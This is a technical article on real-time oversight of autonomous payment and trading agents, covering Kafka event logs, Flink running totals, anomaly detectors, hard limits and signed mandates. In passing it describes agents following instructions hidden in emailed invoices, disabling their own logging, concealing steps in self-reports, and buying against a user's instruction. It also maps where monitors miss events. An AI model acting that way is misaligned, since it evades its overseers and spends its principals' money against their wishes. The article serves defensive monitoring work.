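# Real-time event streaming and anomaly detection as oversight for autonomous financial agents

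## Autonomous financial agents and what it means to monitor them as they act

A financial agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that can move money or place orders without a person confirming each action. A company can use one to pay its suppliers, and an investor can give one a brokerage account and a strategy to follow. Monitoring such an agent in real time means recording each action as it happens, comparing it with the agent's usual behaviour and permissions, and deciding, often in a fraction of a second, whether to let it proceed. This relies mainly on event streaming, which carries the records from their source to the programs that analyse them, and anomaly detection, which measures how far an action departs from normal.

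Software has traded and paid bills for decades. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) sorts financial automation into three generations: algorithmic finance, machine-learning finance and agentic finance. Early systems automated narrow rules or single predictions, while agentic systems take part in the whole workflow, from gathering information to carrying out the decision. On this account, the generations differ more in how much they automate than in how sophisticated their models are. This matters for supervision because a programmer can list most of the ways a rule-based payment program might fail, but an agent that reads an invoice, interprets it and chooses its next step can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand.

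### Payment agents and trading agents

Payment agents pay bills or buy things. In September 2026 Mastercard introduced a virtual card that lets an agent shop online without asking the cardholder before each purchase, as Sataua reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Cardholders can cap spending, restrict retailers or require their approval for each purchase. Most shoppers seem likely to require approval. In a survey of fashion shoppers in the US and UK, 7% said they would let an assistant buy without it, even under conditions set in advance.

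Businesses have a stronger reason to delegate because many of their invoices are recurring and predictable, as Smith points out in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*. In a live pilot in October 2026, an agent run by the finance platform BILL paid approved supplier invoices by card through the suppliers' own web portals, where finance staff often had to type in the details themselves. BILL registers the agent in a Visa directory, and Billtrust, which handles the supplier side, uses the same protocol to recognise the agent and let it in, according to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*. Tipalti, another vendor, sells an agent that covers the whole process, from capturing the invoice to reconciling the payment, and lets finance staff choose which steps it performs alone.

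Some agents pay other machines. Mastercard (2026) launched a service for this in June, designed to handle payments as small as a fraction of a cent. *Mastercard* (2026), a German trade report from etailment, describes a demonstration in which an agent prepared an advertising campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments to two suppliers under a single approved budget, buying social-media data and eight advertising images. It signed a receipt for each payment, which the supplier could check and then deliver without waiting for the money. A monitor that tracked only settlement would therefore have detected the spending after the suppliers had delivered.

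*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading agent's work as a loop in which the agent perceives market information, stores experience, reasons about what to do, executes a trade and learns from the outcome. Of the 185 studies it surveys, only 80 tested a system that issued tradable actions and was then subject to their results, on historical data, in simulation or in a live market.

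Retail investors can already use such agents. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own agents to a dedicated trading account. With its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 of these accounts holding over $100 million, or around $1,000 each. By the end of September, Robinhood (2026) reported more than 150,000 accounts and announced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the built-in agents that week, but Robinhood promised them "soon" to eligible US customers. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect their own agents.

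Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants or tightly constrained executors. The products on sale fit that description loosely. Robinhood's in-app agents ask for approval of each trade by default, but the customer can turn the setting off at any time, and the company plans to let agents carry out standing instructions while the customer sleeps.

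### Why speed matters

Robinhood warned in the disclosures for its May launch that agent-driven strategies can move quickly and may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The same disclosures make customers responsible for reviewing the account's activity and checking that the agent is operating as intended, so customers who take this seriously need help from software.

Human reviewers can also fall behind agents that do slower work. A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay about 200 supplier invoices a day, a job close to what BILL and Tipalti now sell. The invoices have a mean of $400 and a standard deviation of $150, so about $80,000 leaves the company's account on an ordinary day. A clerk who spent three minutes on each invoice would need ten hours to check them all. If the agent takes 20 seconds per invoice, it finishes in little more than an hour, and by then the clerk has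 checked about 22.

Slow monitoring is a problem because some payments can't be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a charge, so a reviewer who catches an error late may still be able to recover the money. Confirmed transfers on a public blockchain have no dispute procedure, and Mastercard's machine payments can settle in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that a single failure by an agent with access to a brokerage account can mean an immediate, realised loss. An alert an hour later would come too late to prevent that loss, though it may help prevent the next one.

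### One payment from request to review

Suppose that at 10:42 the accounts-payable agent decides to pay an $850 invoice from a packaging supplier. It makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, in this case the bank's payment interface. The software around the agent writes down an event, a timestamped record of the action that lists the agent, supplier, bank account, amount and invoice. The record also includes the agent's mandate, which is its permission to act, and specifies who granted it, for what purpose and up to what amount.

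The event joins a stream, an unending, ordered sequence of events that other programs process as they arrive. Kafka, a widely used system for storing and passing on events, often carries the stream. One program that reads the stream keeps running totals. After this event, its memory might show that the agent has made 61 payments since midnight, worth $24,900 in all, and that this supplier's bank details changed two days ago.

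A detector then scores the payment. The $850 amount is (850 − 400) / 150 = 3 standard deviations above the mean, which is unusual but plausible, because some suppliers do send large bills. The new bank account makes the payment more suspicious, and the detector returns a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company holds any payment that scores above 0.9, so it holds this one. The company could also have allowed the payment or blocked it outright.

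No person has taken part up to this point, and the whole sequence can run in well under a second. A clerk then calls the supplier, using a number on file from before the change, and asks whether the new account is genuine. The clerk releases or cancels the payment and records the answer, which the company can later use to correct the detector.

### Detectors, gates and hard limits

People often use "monitoring" to mean both detectors and gates. A detector is a rule or model that scores an action or raises an alert but does not itself stop anything. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The program that returned 0.91 was a detector, and the rule that held every payment above 0.9 was a gate. A gate can also rely on a person, as Robinhood's approval setting does.

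A hard limit is a fixed rule, such as a maximum amount, that is enforced outside the agent without estimating any probability. In Mastercard's service for machine payments, a business defines the permitted purchases and the spending limit, and the system applies them at the point of payment, according to The Paypers' account of a pilot in Singapore, *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. Robinhood's dedicated account is a simpler way to limit an agent, which can access only the money the customer has put there.

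Hard limits are dependable but blunt. If the packaging company's customer caps each payment at $2,000, no argument or disguise will get a $2,001 payment through, but a forged invoice for $1,900 will pass. So would 200 of them in a day, for a loss of $380,000, unless a second limit applied to the daily total. A detector can catch an $850 payment to a suspicious account, which no sensible cap would stop, but it will also miss some bad payments, and nobody can say beforehand which. Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research, quoted by Lichtenberg, says that "probability is not a guarantee". Hua was speaking of work to make models fail less often, but the same is true of a detector outside the model. An operator who needs certainty about the largest possible loss needs a hard limit.

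### Four measures of a detector's errors

The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams* describes a detector already in use in accounts payable. It compares each invoice with the vendor's billing history and flags departures from it during approval, before anyone schedules a payment. BILL flagged around $1.5 billion in customer payments in its 2026 fiscal year. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes both simple mistakes and payments that were merely unusual. To judge a detector, one needs to know how many bad payments it flagged and how many it missed, and the same counts for legitimate payments.

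The table gives such counts for the running example over 50 working days, or 10,000 payments. The numbers are illustrative. A payment is "bad" if the company would have refused it had it known the facts, for example because the invoice was forged, the payment was a duplicate or the amount was wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad payments | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate payments | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
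| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate actions that the detector flags, is 199 / 9,950, or 2%. Recall, the share of bad actions that it flags, is 40 / 50, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged actions that are bad, is 40 / 239, or about 17%.

In the table, five alerts in six are false even though the false-positive rate is 2%, because that rate is the share of legitimate payments flagged, and legitimate payments outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1. Readers new to the subject often mistake the rate for the share of alerts that are false. Recall is harder to measure in live operation. The company learns about the 199 false alarms when clerks investigate them, but it learns about the 10 missed payments only if a supplier complains or an auditor finds them, so measured recall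 tends to be too high.

### Where the method comes from

In the 1990s, several research groups developed the idea of drawing conclusions from events as they arrive. David Luckham directed the Rapide project at Stanford, K. Mani Chandy worked on Infospheres at the California Institute of Technology, and John Bates led the work at Cambridge that became Apama. Luckham's book *The Power of Events* (2002) became the field's standard account. It called the approach complex event processing (CEP), which means matching a stream against described sequences of events. A common illustration is a system that receives separate reports of church bells, a man in a tuxedo with a woman in a white gown, and rice flying through the air, and infers that a wedding is taking place even though no report mentions one.

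An early commercial use of event processing in finance was to drive automated trading. Bates and Giles Nelson founded a company around Apama in 1999, and its software let trading firms describe a pattern in market data and send an order when the pattern appeared. Progress Software bought the company in 2005 for $25 million. Supervising automated trading requires much the same technology, applied to a stream of orders instead of prices.

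Credit-card fraud detection became another application and supplied the other half of the method. Card issuers had been scoring transactions with statistical models since the early 1990s. An issuer has to answer while the customer waits, so it computes a score from the purchase and the card's recent history, compares the score with a threshold, and approves or declines the purchase. The $850 invoice went through these same steps.

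### What changes when the monitored party is an agent

Card-fraud systems mostly look for someone using a credential that the bank issued to somebody else, and automation is one of the signs. Sheryl Shinn, chief information officer of Hometown Financial Group, told Banker & Tradesman that current tools analyse typing cadence and mouse movements, and block the transaction if these suggest a bot. Automation is an unreliable sign of fraud when the customer has authorised the bot. In the invoice pilot, by contrast, the agent's registration is meant to satisfy the checks that websites use to keep bots out.

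A financial agent normally uses its own credential, from the expected machine, in the name of the party that appointed it. A payment can therefore pass every identity check and still be wrong, because the agent misread an amount, followed an instruction someone hid in an invoice's text, or bought something outside its mandate. The monitor then has to judge whether the owner wanted the action. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records who authorised an agent and what it was authorised to buy, so a monitor can compare the action with that record. The record does not settle who pays for a mistake. When Sataua asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard pointed back to the record.

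Agents also leave a more detailed record than cardholders do. A card issuer sees the purchase and very little of what led up to it. An agent reaches the outside world through tool calls, and its operator can log all of them, including those that move no money. In the case of the packaging supplier, the bank would see only the payment, while the operator's log might show that the agent opened an email, changed the supplier's bank details and two days later paid the new account.

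Agents generate a large volume of such records. Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which is roughly 200 uses for every agent account opened. Roberts describes this activity as agents "transacting", but the tools also supply market data, so the number of trades is presumably much smaller. The full trail may also be split between several parties. Robinhood can record the requests that reach its servers, but it says it does not supervise or audit the outside agents that customers connect. Whatever such an agent read or worked out before making a request stays with the customer and the customer's AI provider.

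## Recording each agent action as an event with Kafka

When the accounts-payable agent decides to pay the $850 packaging invoice, the software around it records the decision as an event. A monitor can use only the information in that event. Many companies keep such records in Kafka, an open-source system that LinkedIn built and released in 2011. The Apache Software Foundation now maintains it, and the current release, 4.4.0, came out in October 2026.

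Kafka appeals to small operators because it keeps events in a fixed order and lets several programs read them independently, as many times as needed. An agent that makes 200 payments a day doesn't need Kafka's capacity, since an ordinary database table could hold its events for years.

### A log divided into partitions

Kafka stores events in an append-only log, so programs can add events at the end but cannot edit earlier ones. Each event has a permanent number, its offset, which marks its place in the log. Related events, such as all payments, form a topic. Kafka splits a topic into partitions so that several servers, called brokers, can share the work. Each partition is a separate log with its own offsets.

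A program that writes events usually attaches a key to each one, such as the agent's identifier. Kafka converts the key to a number, divides it by the number of partitions and uses the remainder to choose the partition, as the programming site Baeldung explains. If an agent's key converts to 17 and the topic has six partitions, the remainder is 5, so all of that agent's events go to partition 5. If an engineer later adds two partitions, 17 divided by 8 leaves 1, so the agent's new events go to partition 1 while its old ones stay in partition 5.

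According to Apache Kafka's *Introduction*, every reader of a partition receives its events in the exact order they were written. Kafka does not guarantee order across partitions or topics. Suppose the company sends tool calls to one topic and payments to another. At 10:41:50 an agent changes a supplier's bank details, and at 10:42:00 it pays the new account. If the detector is a minute behind on the tool-call topic, it scores the payment before it reads the change, and the payment looks routine.

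The simplest remedy is to put both kinds of event in one topic, with the agent's identifier as the key. However, this loads partitions unevenly when some agents are much more active than others. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) drew on production traffic from six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. With agent keys, all of that agent's payments would go to a single partition, and adding servers would not reduce its load. Agent keys also spread events about each supplier across partitions, so a program that totals payments by supplier has to regroup them first.

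Even a single partition preserves only the order in which events are written to it. If the agent's software and the bank's interface both write to it, a network delay can put the later action first. Stream processors handle this by comparing event times and using watermarks to decide how long to wait for late events.

### Copies and acknowledgements

Kafka normally keeps several copies of each partition on different brokers, commonly three in production. One broker, the leader, accepts new events and the others copy them. The copies that have kept up are called in-sync replicas. Apache Kafka's *Design* defines an event as committed once every in-sync replica has it, and readers receive only committed events.

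The program that sends an event to Kafka chooses how much confirmation to wait for. It can continue immediately, wait for the leader, or wait for all in-sync replicas, which takes around 10 milliseconds, a small delay for a payment. The last option covers only the replicas in sync at that moment. If two of three brokers are down, Kafka confirms the event once the remaining broker has it, and the event is lost if that broker fails too. The operator can require at least two in-sync replicas, but Kafka then refuses the event when only one remains, and the company must either stop paying or pay without a record.

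Copies protect the log against machine failure, but a dishonest administrator with enough rights can delete a topic and every copy of it. Apache Kafka is also not designed to handle malicious servers. A company that expects to use the log as evidence should keep another copy under someone else's control, or chain the records together with cryptographic hashes so that later changes can be detected.

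### Consumers and replay

A consumer, which is a program that reads events, asks a broker for all events from a given offset onwards. Several consumers can divide a topic between them as a consumer group. Kafka assigns each partition to one member of the group, which keeps the partition's events in order and lets a single offset record the group's progress through it. The detector, the archive and the program that keeps running totals can each form their own group, so a slow archive doesn't hold up the detector.

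Kafka does not delete an event when a program reads it. If engineers find that the detector has misread euro amounts since Monday, they can fix the error, move the detector back to Monday's offset and score the payments again. They can also run a new detector over last month's events to see what it would have flagged. Replayed events must not reach any program that sends payments, because it would send the same payments again.

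A replay can go back only as far as the operator has kept the events. Operators typically keep them for a week in general use, but a supplier may complain two months after a payment went to the wrong account. Kafka also offers log compaction, which removes older events when a newer one has the same key. This works well for a list of suppliers' current bank accounts, but an audit trail needs the older events too. In the packaging case, compaction could erase the old account number, which the clerk needs to see what changed.

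Newer versions of Kafka can also distribute events individually, through share groups. According to Spring (2025), a Java framework project, the broker counts attempts to deliver each event and by default stops after five. Share groups suit a queue of alerts for clerks, where order matters little. They are risky for a detector, because a malformed payment event that crashed it five times would go unscored unless someone checked for such cases.

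### Why a payment can still go out twice

If a program saves its position before it processes an event and then crashes, the event may go unprocessed (at-most-once delivery), and the $850 payment might never be scored. If it saves its position afterwards, its replacement may process the same event again after a crash (at-least-once delivery). The running total might then include the payment twice and show 62 payments worth $25,750 instead of 61 worth $24,900. Kafka defaults to at-least-once delivery, which is better for monitoring because a program can remove duplicates but can't score an event it never received.

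Exactly-once processing removes both errors, within limits. Kafka numbers each writer's events, so a broker can discard a duplicate that the writer sends after an acknowledgement is lost. Kafka's transactions also save a program's results and its new position in the input stream together. If the program crashes halfway, neither takes effect, and readers that accept only committed transactions never receive the partial results.

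The guarantee covers only results written back to Kafka, so it does not cover a bank transfer. A payment program might read the approved $850 request, call the bank, and crash after the bank has paid but before the Kafka transaction is complete. Kafka then aborts the transaction, the replacement program reads the request again, and the bank pays a second time. Kafka's log shows one completed request, but the supplier has received $1,700.

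To prevent this, the payment program sends an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended payment that stays the same on every attempt. The bank stores the key with the result. If a second request has the same key, the bank returns the stored result without moving any money. The program has to save the key before its first call because, if it crashes, its replacement might otherwise have to generate a new key.

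A language model agent that receives a timeout may retry the payment, and if the surrounding software creates a new key for each tool call, the bank cannot recognise the repeat. In the simulated traffic that Srivastava and Paul built, 20.3% of settlements fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries use a new key and pay twice, which gives about nine double payments per hundred settlements. The simulation represents tiny payments between machines, so the rate for invoices may well differ, but the mechanism is the same. The accounts-payable company can avoid these double payments by building the key from the supplier number and invoice number, plus an instalment number where a bill is due in parts.

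### One event, field by field

The following record describes the packaging payment. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Question a detector can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | evt-20931 | Is this a second copy of the same record? |
| Agent identifier | ap-agent-7 | Is the action normal for this agent? |
| Principal | Finance department | How much have this owner's agents spent in total? |
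| Mandate | M-118: supplier invoices up to $2,000 | Does the payment fall within the permission? |
| Tool name | create_payment | Does this agent normally use this tool? |
| Arguments | Account, currency, payment reference | Do the details match the invoice? |
| Amount | $850 | How far is it from the usual $400? |
| Payee | Packaging supplier, account ending 4471 | Has this account received money before? |
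| Quoted price | $850, from the purchase order | Did the supplier charge what it had quoted? |
| Request identifier | Supplier 52, invoice 3308 | Has the agent already paid for this? |
| Idempotency key | 52-3308-1 | Is this another attempt at the same payment? |
| Context sources | Emailed invoice, supplier database | Could outside text have influenced the agent? |
| Event time | 10:42:00.120 | How quickly is the agent paying? |
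| Log time | 10:42:00.135 | How late did the record arrive? |

In a well-built system, the request identifier and the idempotency key are nearly redundant. But if a fault gives a retry a new key, the bank pays twice, and the shared request identifier still shows that both payments were for one invoice. Without that identifier, Srivastava and Paul point out, a duplicate charge and a genuine repeat purchase can be identical in amount, service and timing.

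The quoted price lets a detector distinguish a large bill from an inflated one. The packaging invoice is unusually large, but it matches the purchase order, so the amount is less suspicious than the new bank account. Recording the sources of the agent's context makes it possible to check whether an instruction hidden in outside text, such as an emailed invoice, reached the agent.

Designers should also check which fields their systems fill in. In the production settlements behind the benchmark, every record had an agent identifier, but only 0.47% had a session identifier, which groups actions from the same stretch of work. A detector that relied on sessions would have had very few to compare.

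### How payment protocols record permission

The mandate field in the table only refers to a permission, so a monitor also needs evidence that the principal granted it. Several new protocols supply this evidence in signed form. The most detailed is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's standardisation continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

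AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two documents. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. If the user will be away when the agent buys, the process runs as follows:

1. The user approves an "open" mandate on a screen that no language model controls. It sets limits and includes the agent's public key. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include permitted payees, an amount range and a total budget for repeated payments.
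2. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the exact terms.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate that contains a hash of those terms, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the limits, using ordinary code and no language model.
5. They return signed receipts, including when they refuse.

Refusals are useful to a monitor because an agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its limits may be faulty or under someone else's influence. In the related Universal Commerce Protocol, *AP2 Mandates* requires the agent's platform to sign a document that already contains the merchant's signature. If either side later produces different terms, the signatures won't match.

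AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, to stop it from using one permission for several purchases. An operator that logs every presentation can detect when an agent has shown the same mandate to more than one shop, which a merchant can't tell from a single checkout.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent serves a similar purpose to AP2's mandates. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its web requests with a registered key, which mainly establishes which agent is making the request and whether the request is for browsing or payment.

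x402, a protocol for payments between machines, records much less about permission. A server answers a request with the web's "payment required" code, 402, and a price. The agent pays and then receives the result. The signed transfer shows that the holder of a wallet's key approved an amount and a recipient, but not what the owner had asked for. Srivastava and Paul warn that on payment systems with refunds, an owner could falsely deny having authorised a purchase, because "nothing records what was delegated". That is too sweeping where the parties use AP2, which even includes a sample transaction over x402.

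A monitor still needs to check payments that have a valid mandate. A forged $850 invoice in the name of a permitted supplier can satisfy the payee and amount limits. AP2's sample mandates identify merchants by name and website, so a change of bank account might not break any rule. The mandates also omit the events that led to the payment, such as the email that asked for the new account. The specification leaves others to decide how long to keep the evidence and how to retrieve it.

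*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the user's instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes a task reference, bound to limits the user has approved, that each company would store with its own record.

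The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The accounts-payable company can link its records more easily because it controls the agent, the mandate and the accounts database, and can put the same reference in all three.

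### Tracing the steps behind a payment

Software engineers already use such references to follow a request from one program to another. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, represents each job as a trace and each step within it as a span. A span has a start time, an end time and a link to the step that caused it, and all spans in a trace share an identifier.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for the steps an agent takes, such as calling a model or executing a tool, and for details such as the agent's identifier. A trace of the packaging payment might show the agent reading the invoice, looking up the supplier and calling the bank. If the payment event includes the trace identifier, a clerk who receives an alert can go straight to those steps, even if the company uses agents from several vendors.

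Ordinary tracing is unsuitable as the only record for three reasons. Tool arguments are optional in the conventions because they can contain sensitive data, but in a payment they include the amount and the account. Engineers often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A 10% sample is enough to find a slow program, but it would omit about 180 of the agent's 200 daily payments. Finally, tracing software normally exports a span when the step finishes, and by then the bank may have sent the money. The company therefore needs to record a separate event for every payment before the call to the bank.

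### Who writes the log

A detector can't score an action that never reaches the log, so it matters what writes the log. The worst option is to have the language model report its own actions, since it can omit, misdescribe or conceal a step. Code around the model can automatically record each tool call, the documents the agent read and any reasoning it wrote out. This gives the richest log, but if the agent can run commands on the same machine, a mistake or a hidden instruction might lead it to disable the logging.

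A proxy is a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through. It can record the exact request and the bank's reply even if the agent's own log is wrong. Its coverage is complete only if the agent has no other way to access the money, which in practice means that only the proxy holds the bank credential. If someone gives the agent a web browser with a saved company card, purchases made there will bypass the proxy. The proxy also can't record what the agent did internally before making a request.

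The bank's log covers all transfers from the account, whichever program requested them. But it contains little about the invoice or the mandate, and may arrive only after the money has gone. It is most useful as a check on the other logs. For example, if the bank lists 203 payments on a day when the proxy recorded 200, someone has to explain why three are missing from the proxy's log.

Records can also disappear between two of the company's own systems. If the payment program marks an invoice as approved in the accounts database but crashes before sending an event to Kafka, the monitor will never receive a record of the approval. Sending the event first creates the opposite problem, since a crash between the two steps would leave Kafka with an event for an approval that is missing from the database.

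A transactional outbox solves this with an extra table in the accounts database. The program saves the approved payment and its event in one database transaction, so the database keeps both or neither. A second program, the relay, reads the events from that table and sends them to Kafka. If the relay crashes after sending an event but before marking it as sent, it sends the event again, and consumers use the event identifier to discard the duplicate.

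The outbox does not cover the bank, which is outside both the database and Kafka. The payment program should therefore save the request, with its idempotency key, before calling the bank, and save the outcome as a second event afterwards. If the program crashes during the call, its replacement finds a request with no outcome and can safely repeat it with the same key.

The proxy can number each agent's actions consecutively, so that a jump from 411 to 413 shows that an event is missing. Kafka's offsets aren't reliable for this because compaction and transactions leave harmless gaps in them. Numbering can't reveal a loss if events stop altogether, so the proxy should also send a regular signal to distinguish an idle agent from a broken connection.

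Some losses don't appear in any of these logs. Srivastava and Paul describe a case where the buyer pays the full price and the seller delivers a cheaper grade of service, which can't be detected at any of the five levels at which they observe a payment. The packaging supplier could similarly bill for 1,000 boxes and ship 800. The invoice, the mandate and the bank transfer would all match, and the company would find the shortage only if the warehouse counted the boxes and someone added that count to the stream.

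## Computing running totals and baselines with Flink

The record of the $850 packaging payment gives the amount and the account, but a detector also needs the agent's total spending since midnight and the time the supplier's bank details last changed, both of which come from earlier events. A stream processor reads events as they arrive and keeps these values up to date. Companies that keep their events in Kafka often use Flink, another open-source project of the Apache Software Foundation.

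### Keys, state and baselines

Flink divides the stream by a key, such as the agent's identifier. According to Apache Flink's *Windows*, all events with the same key go to the same task, which is one of several copies of the program running in parallel. The task stores the key's data locally as keyed state, so it can update a total without contacting another machine. Before the packaging payment, the agent's state holds a count of 60 payments and a sum of $24,050. The new event raises these to 61 and $24,900.

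To compute totals by supplier, Flink must partition the stream a second time, with the supplier number as the key. It can then store the date supplier 52's bank details last changed and attach that date to each payment to the supplier before the detector scores the payment.

A baseline describes the agent's usual behaviour in numbers and needs little memory. To track the mean and standard deviation of payments, Flink only has to store their count n, their sum S and the sum of their squares Q. The mean is S/n and the variance is Q/n − (S/n)². For 200 payments with a mean of $400 and a standard deviation of $150, S is 80,000 and Q is 36,500,000. Adding the $850 payment raises the mean to about $402 and the standard deviation to about $153, so the payment is then 2.93 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3. The program should therefore score a payment before adding it to the baseline,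 especially for a new agent with few past payments.

### Payments to new payees in the last ten minutes

A burst of payments to unfamiliar accounts may mean that someone has tampered with the supplier database. To count these payments, Flink keeps two lists for each agent: the accounts the agent has paid before and the times of its recent payments to new accounts. For each payment, Flink checks whether the account is new, records the time if it is, and counts how many recorded times fall within the ten minutes up to that payment.

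The table shows six invented events in the order they reach Flink. The agent is working on two invoices at once, and a network delay holds up the record of the 10:41:57 payment.

| Arrival | Event time | Account | Count on arrival | Correct count |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10:33:10 | New | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10:36:40 | Paid before | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10:39:20 | New | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10:42:00 (packaging supplier) | New | 3 | 4 |
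| 5 | 10:41:57 | New | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 10:43:30 | New | 4 | 4 |

The count stays at 4 at the sixth event because the payment from 10:33:10 is now more than ten minutes old. Only the packaging payment gets a wrong count, because the record of an earlier payment arrived after it. If the company flags payments when the count reaches 4, it will miss the packaging payment.

### Three kinds of window

Recalculating a count at every payment takes some custom code. Flink's built-in windows, which group events by time period, are easier to use but can produce different results.

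Tumbling windows have a fixed length and don't overlap. With ten-minute windows, two of the five payments to new accounts fall in the window from 10:30 to 10:40 and the other three in the window from 10:40 to 10:50. Neither window reaches four, although the agent paid four new accounts between 10:39:20 and 10:43:30.

Sliding windows overlap, so they are less likely to split a burst. If a ten-minute window advances every minute, one window runs from 10:33 to 10:43 and contains four payments to new accounts. The overlap adds work because each event now belongs to ten windows. Apache Flink's *Streaming Analytics* gives the example of a 24-hour window that advances every 15 minutes, for which Flink copies each event into 96 windows.

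A session window closes once no event has arrived for a set time, such as five minutes. It can group one stretch of an agent's work even when the records lack a session identifier. But if the agent never pauses that long, the window stays open, and a detector that waits for the session total could wait all day.

Two of Flink's defaults can distort baselines and running totals. Flink creates a window only when an event falls into it, so an hour without payments produces no result instead of a zero. An agent that makes 200 payments in eight working hours would appear to average 25 an hour, when its average over the whole day is about eight. Flink also aligns daily windows to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time unless the programmer sets an offset. In New York, a daily total would reset in the early evening, and an agent could spend two days' allowance in one night.

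### Event time and watermarks

Flink can group events into windows by when they happened (event time) or by when the program handles them (processing time). Processing time is faster because the program never waits for late events, but the results then depend on how quickly events arrive. If a detector restarts after a half-hour outage and reads the backlog in two seconds, half an hour of ordinary payments will look like a sudden burst. Confluent, which sells hosted Kafka and Flink, does not offer processing time in its Flink service.

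With event time, the program needs a limit on how long it waits for delayed events. Flink sets this limit with watermarks, which are markers in the stream showing that all events up to a given event time are assumed to have arrived. The usual method, bounded out-of-orderness, sets the watermark to the latest event time so far minus a fixed allowance. With a five-second allowance, the packaging payment at 10:42:00 moves the watermark to 10:41:55, so the delayed payment from 10:41:57 still counts as on time. A two-second allowance would move the watermark to 10:41:58, and the delayed payment would be late.

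A program that waits for the watermark to reach 10:42:00 therefore gives the packaging payment the correct count of four. However, watermarks advance only when new events arrive. The watermark can't reach 10:42:00 until Flink reads an event from 10:42:05 or later. The next payment is at 10:43:30, so the five-second allowance causes a 90-second wait. The proxy's regular signals that it is running can solve this if they pass through the same partition. With one signal a second, the wait would be little more than five seconds.

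The same allowance means that a window from 10:40 to 10:50 cannot produce a result before 10:50:05. An agent that pays a $400 invoice every 20 seconds spends $1,200 a minute, so it spends about $100 during the extra five seconds. The window's length adds a much larger risk, because the agent could spend another $12,000 in the ten minutes between a bad payment at 10:40 and the result. A detector that has to stop payments should therefore compute its count at each payment. It can score the payment on the events that have arrived, then recompute the count when the watermark passes and alert a clerk if the score has changed.

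### Quiet partitions, late events and wrong clocks

When Flink reads several Kafka partitions, each has its own watermark, and the slowest one limits the progress of all. In an example from Confluent, two of four partitions have reached 1:29 and 1:30, but the windows remain at 1:17 because another partition has only reached that time. If one agent goes idle and its partition receives no new events, that partition can delay the results for every other agent.

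The remedy is to ignore a partition that has been silent for some time, by default up to five minutes in Confluent's service. This creates a risk for monitoring because a broken connection can also make a partition silent. Suppose an agent keeps paying suppliers while its proxy cannot reach Kafka for 20 minutes. The other partitions move the watermark forward, so the missing records are late when they arrive.

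By default, Apache Flink's event-time windows discard late events, so a daily spending total would omit payments the agent made while nobody could monitor it. The program can instead keep a window's state for longer and issue a corrected result, or send late events to a separate output. For payments, the separate output is the minimum, because it lets someone add the missing amounts.

Event-time processing also depends on accurate timestamps. In Kafka, the program that sends an event normally sets its timestamp. If a faulty or malicious program stamps an event with tomorrow's date, the watermark jumps a day ahead and Flink treats the correctly stamped events that follow as late. Kafka can replace the sender's timestamp with the broker's, but the monitor then loses the true event time. It is better to keep both timestamps, as the packaging record does, and to set aside any event whose event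 time is well after its log time.

### Checkpoints and what "exactly once" covers

A detector that loses its memory in a crash is worse than useless for a while. The agent's spending total would return to zero, and every supplier would look like a new payee. Flink prevents this with checkpoints, which are consistent copies of the program's state together with its position in the input. Apache Flink's *Stateful Stream Processing* describes how it takes them:

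1. Flink inserts a marker, called a barrier, into each input stream and notes the Kafka offset at that point.
2. The barrier travels through the program in line with the events. Each task saves its state when the barrier has arrived from all of its inputs.
3. The checkpoint is complete when the barrier has reached the end of every path through the program.

Suppose Flink completes a checkpoint just before the packaging payment, with the total at 60 payments and $24,050. It then reads the payment, raises the total to 61 and $24,900, and crashes. On recovery it restores the old total, returns to the saved offset and reads the payment again, which brings the total back to 61 and $24,900. Flink has processed the event twice, but the event has affected the state only once, which is what exactly-once state means. If the program sent an email alert before the crash, it may still send it a second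 time.

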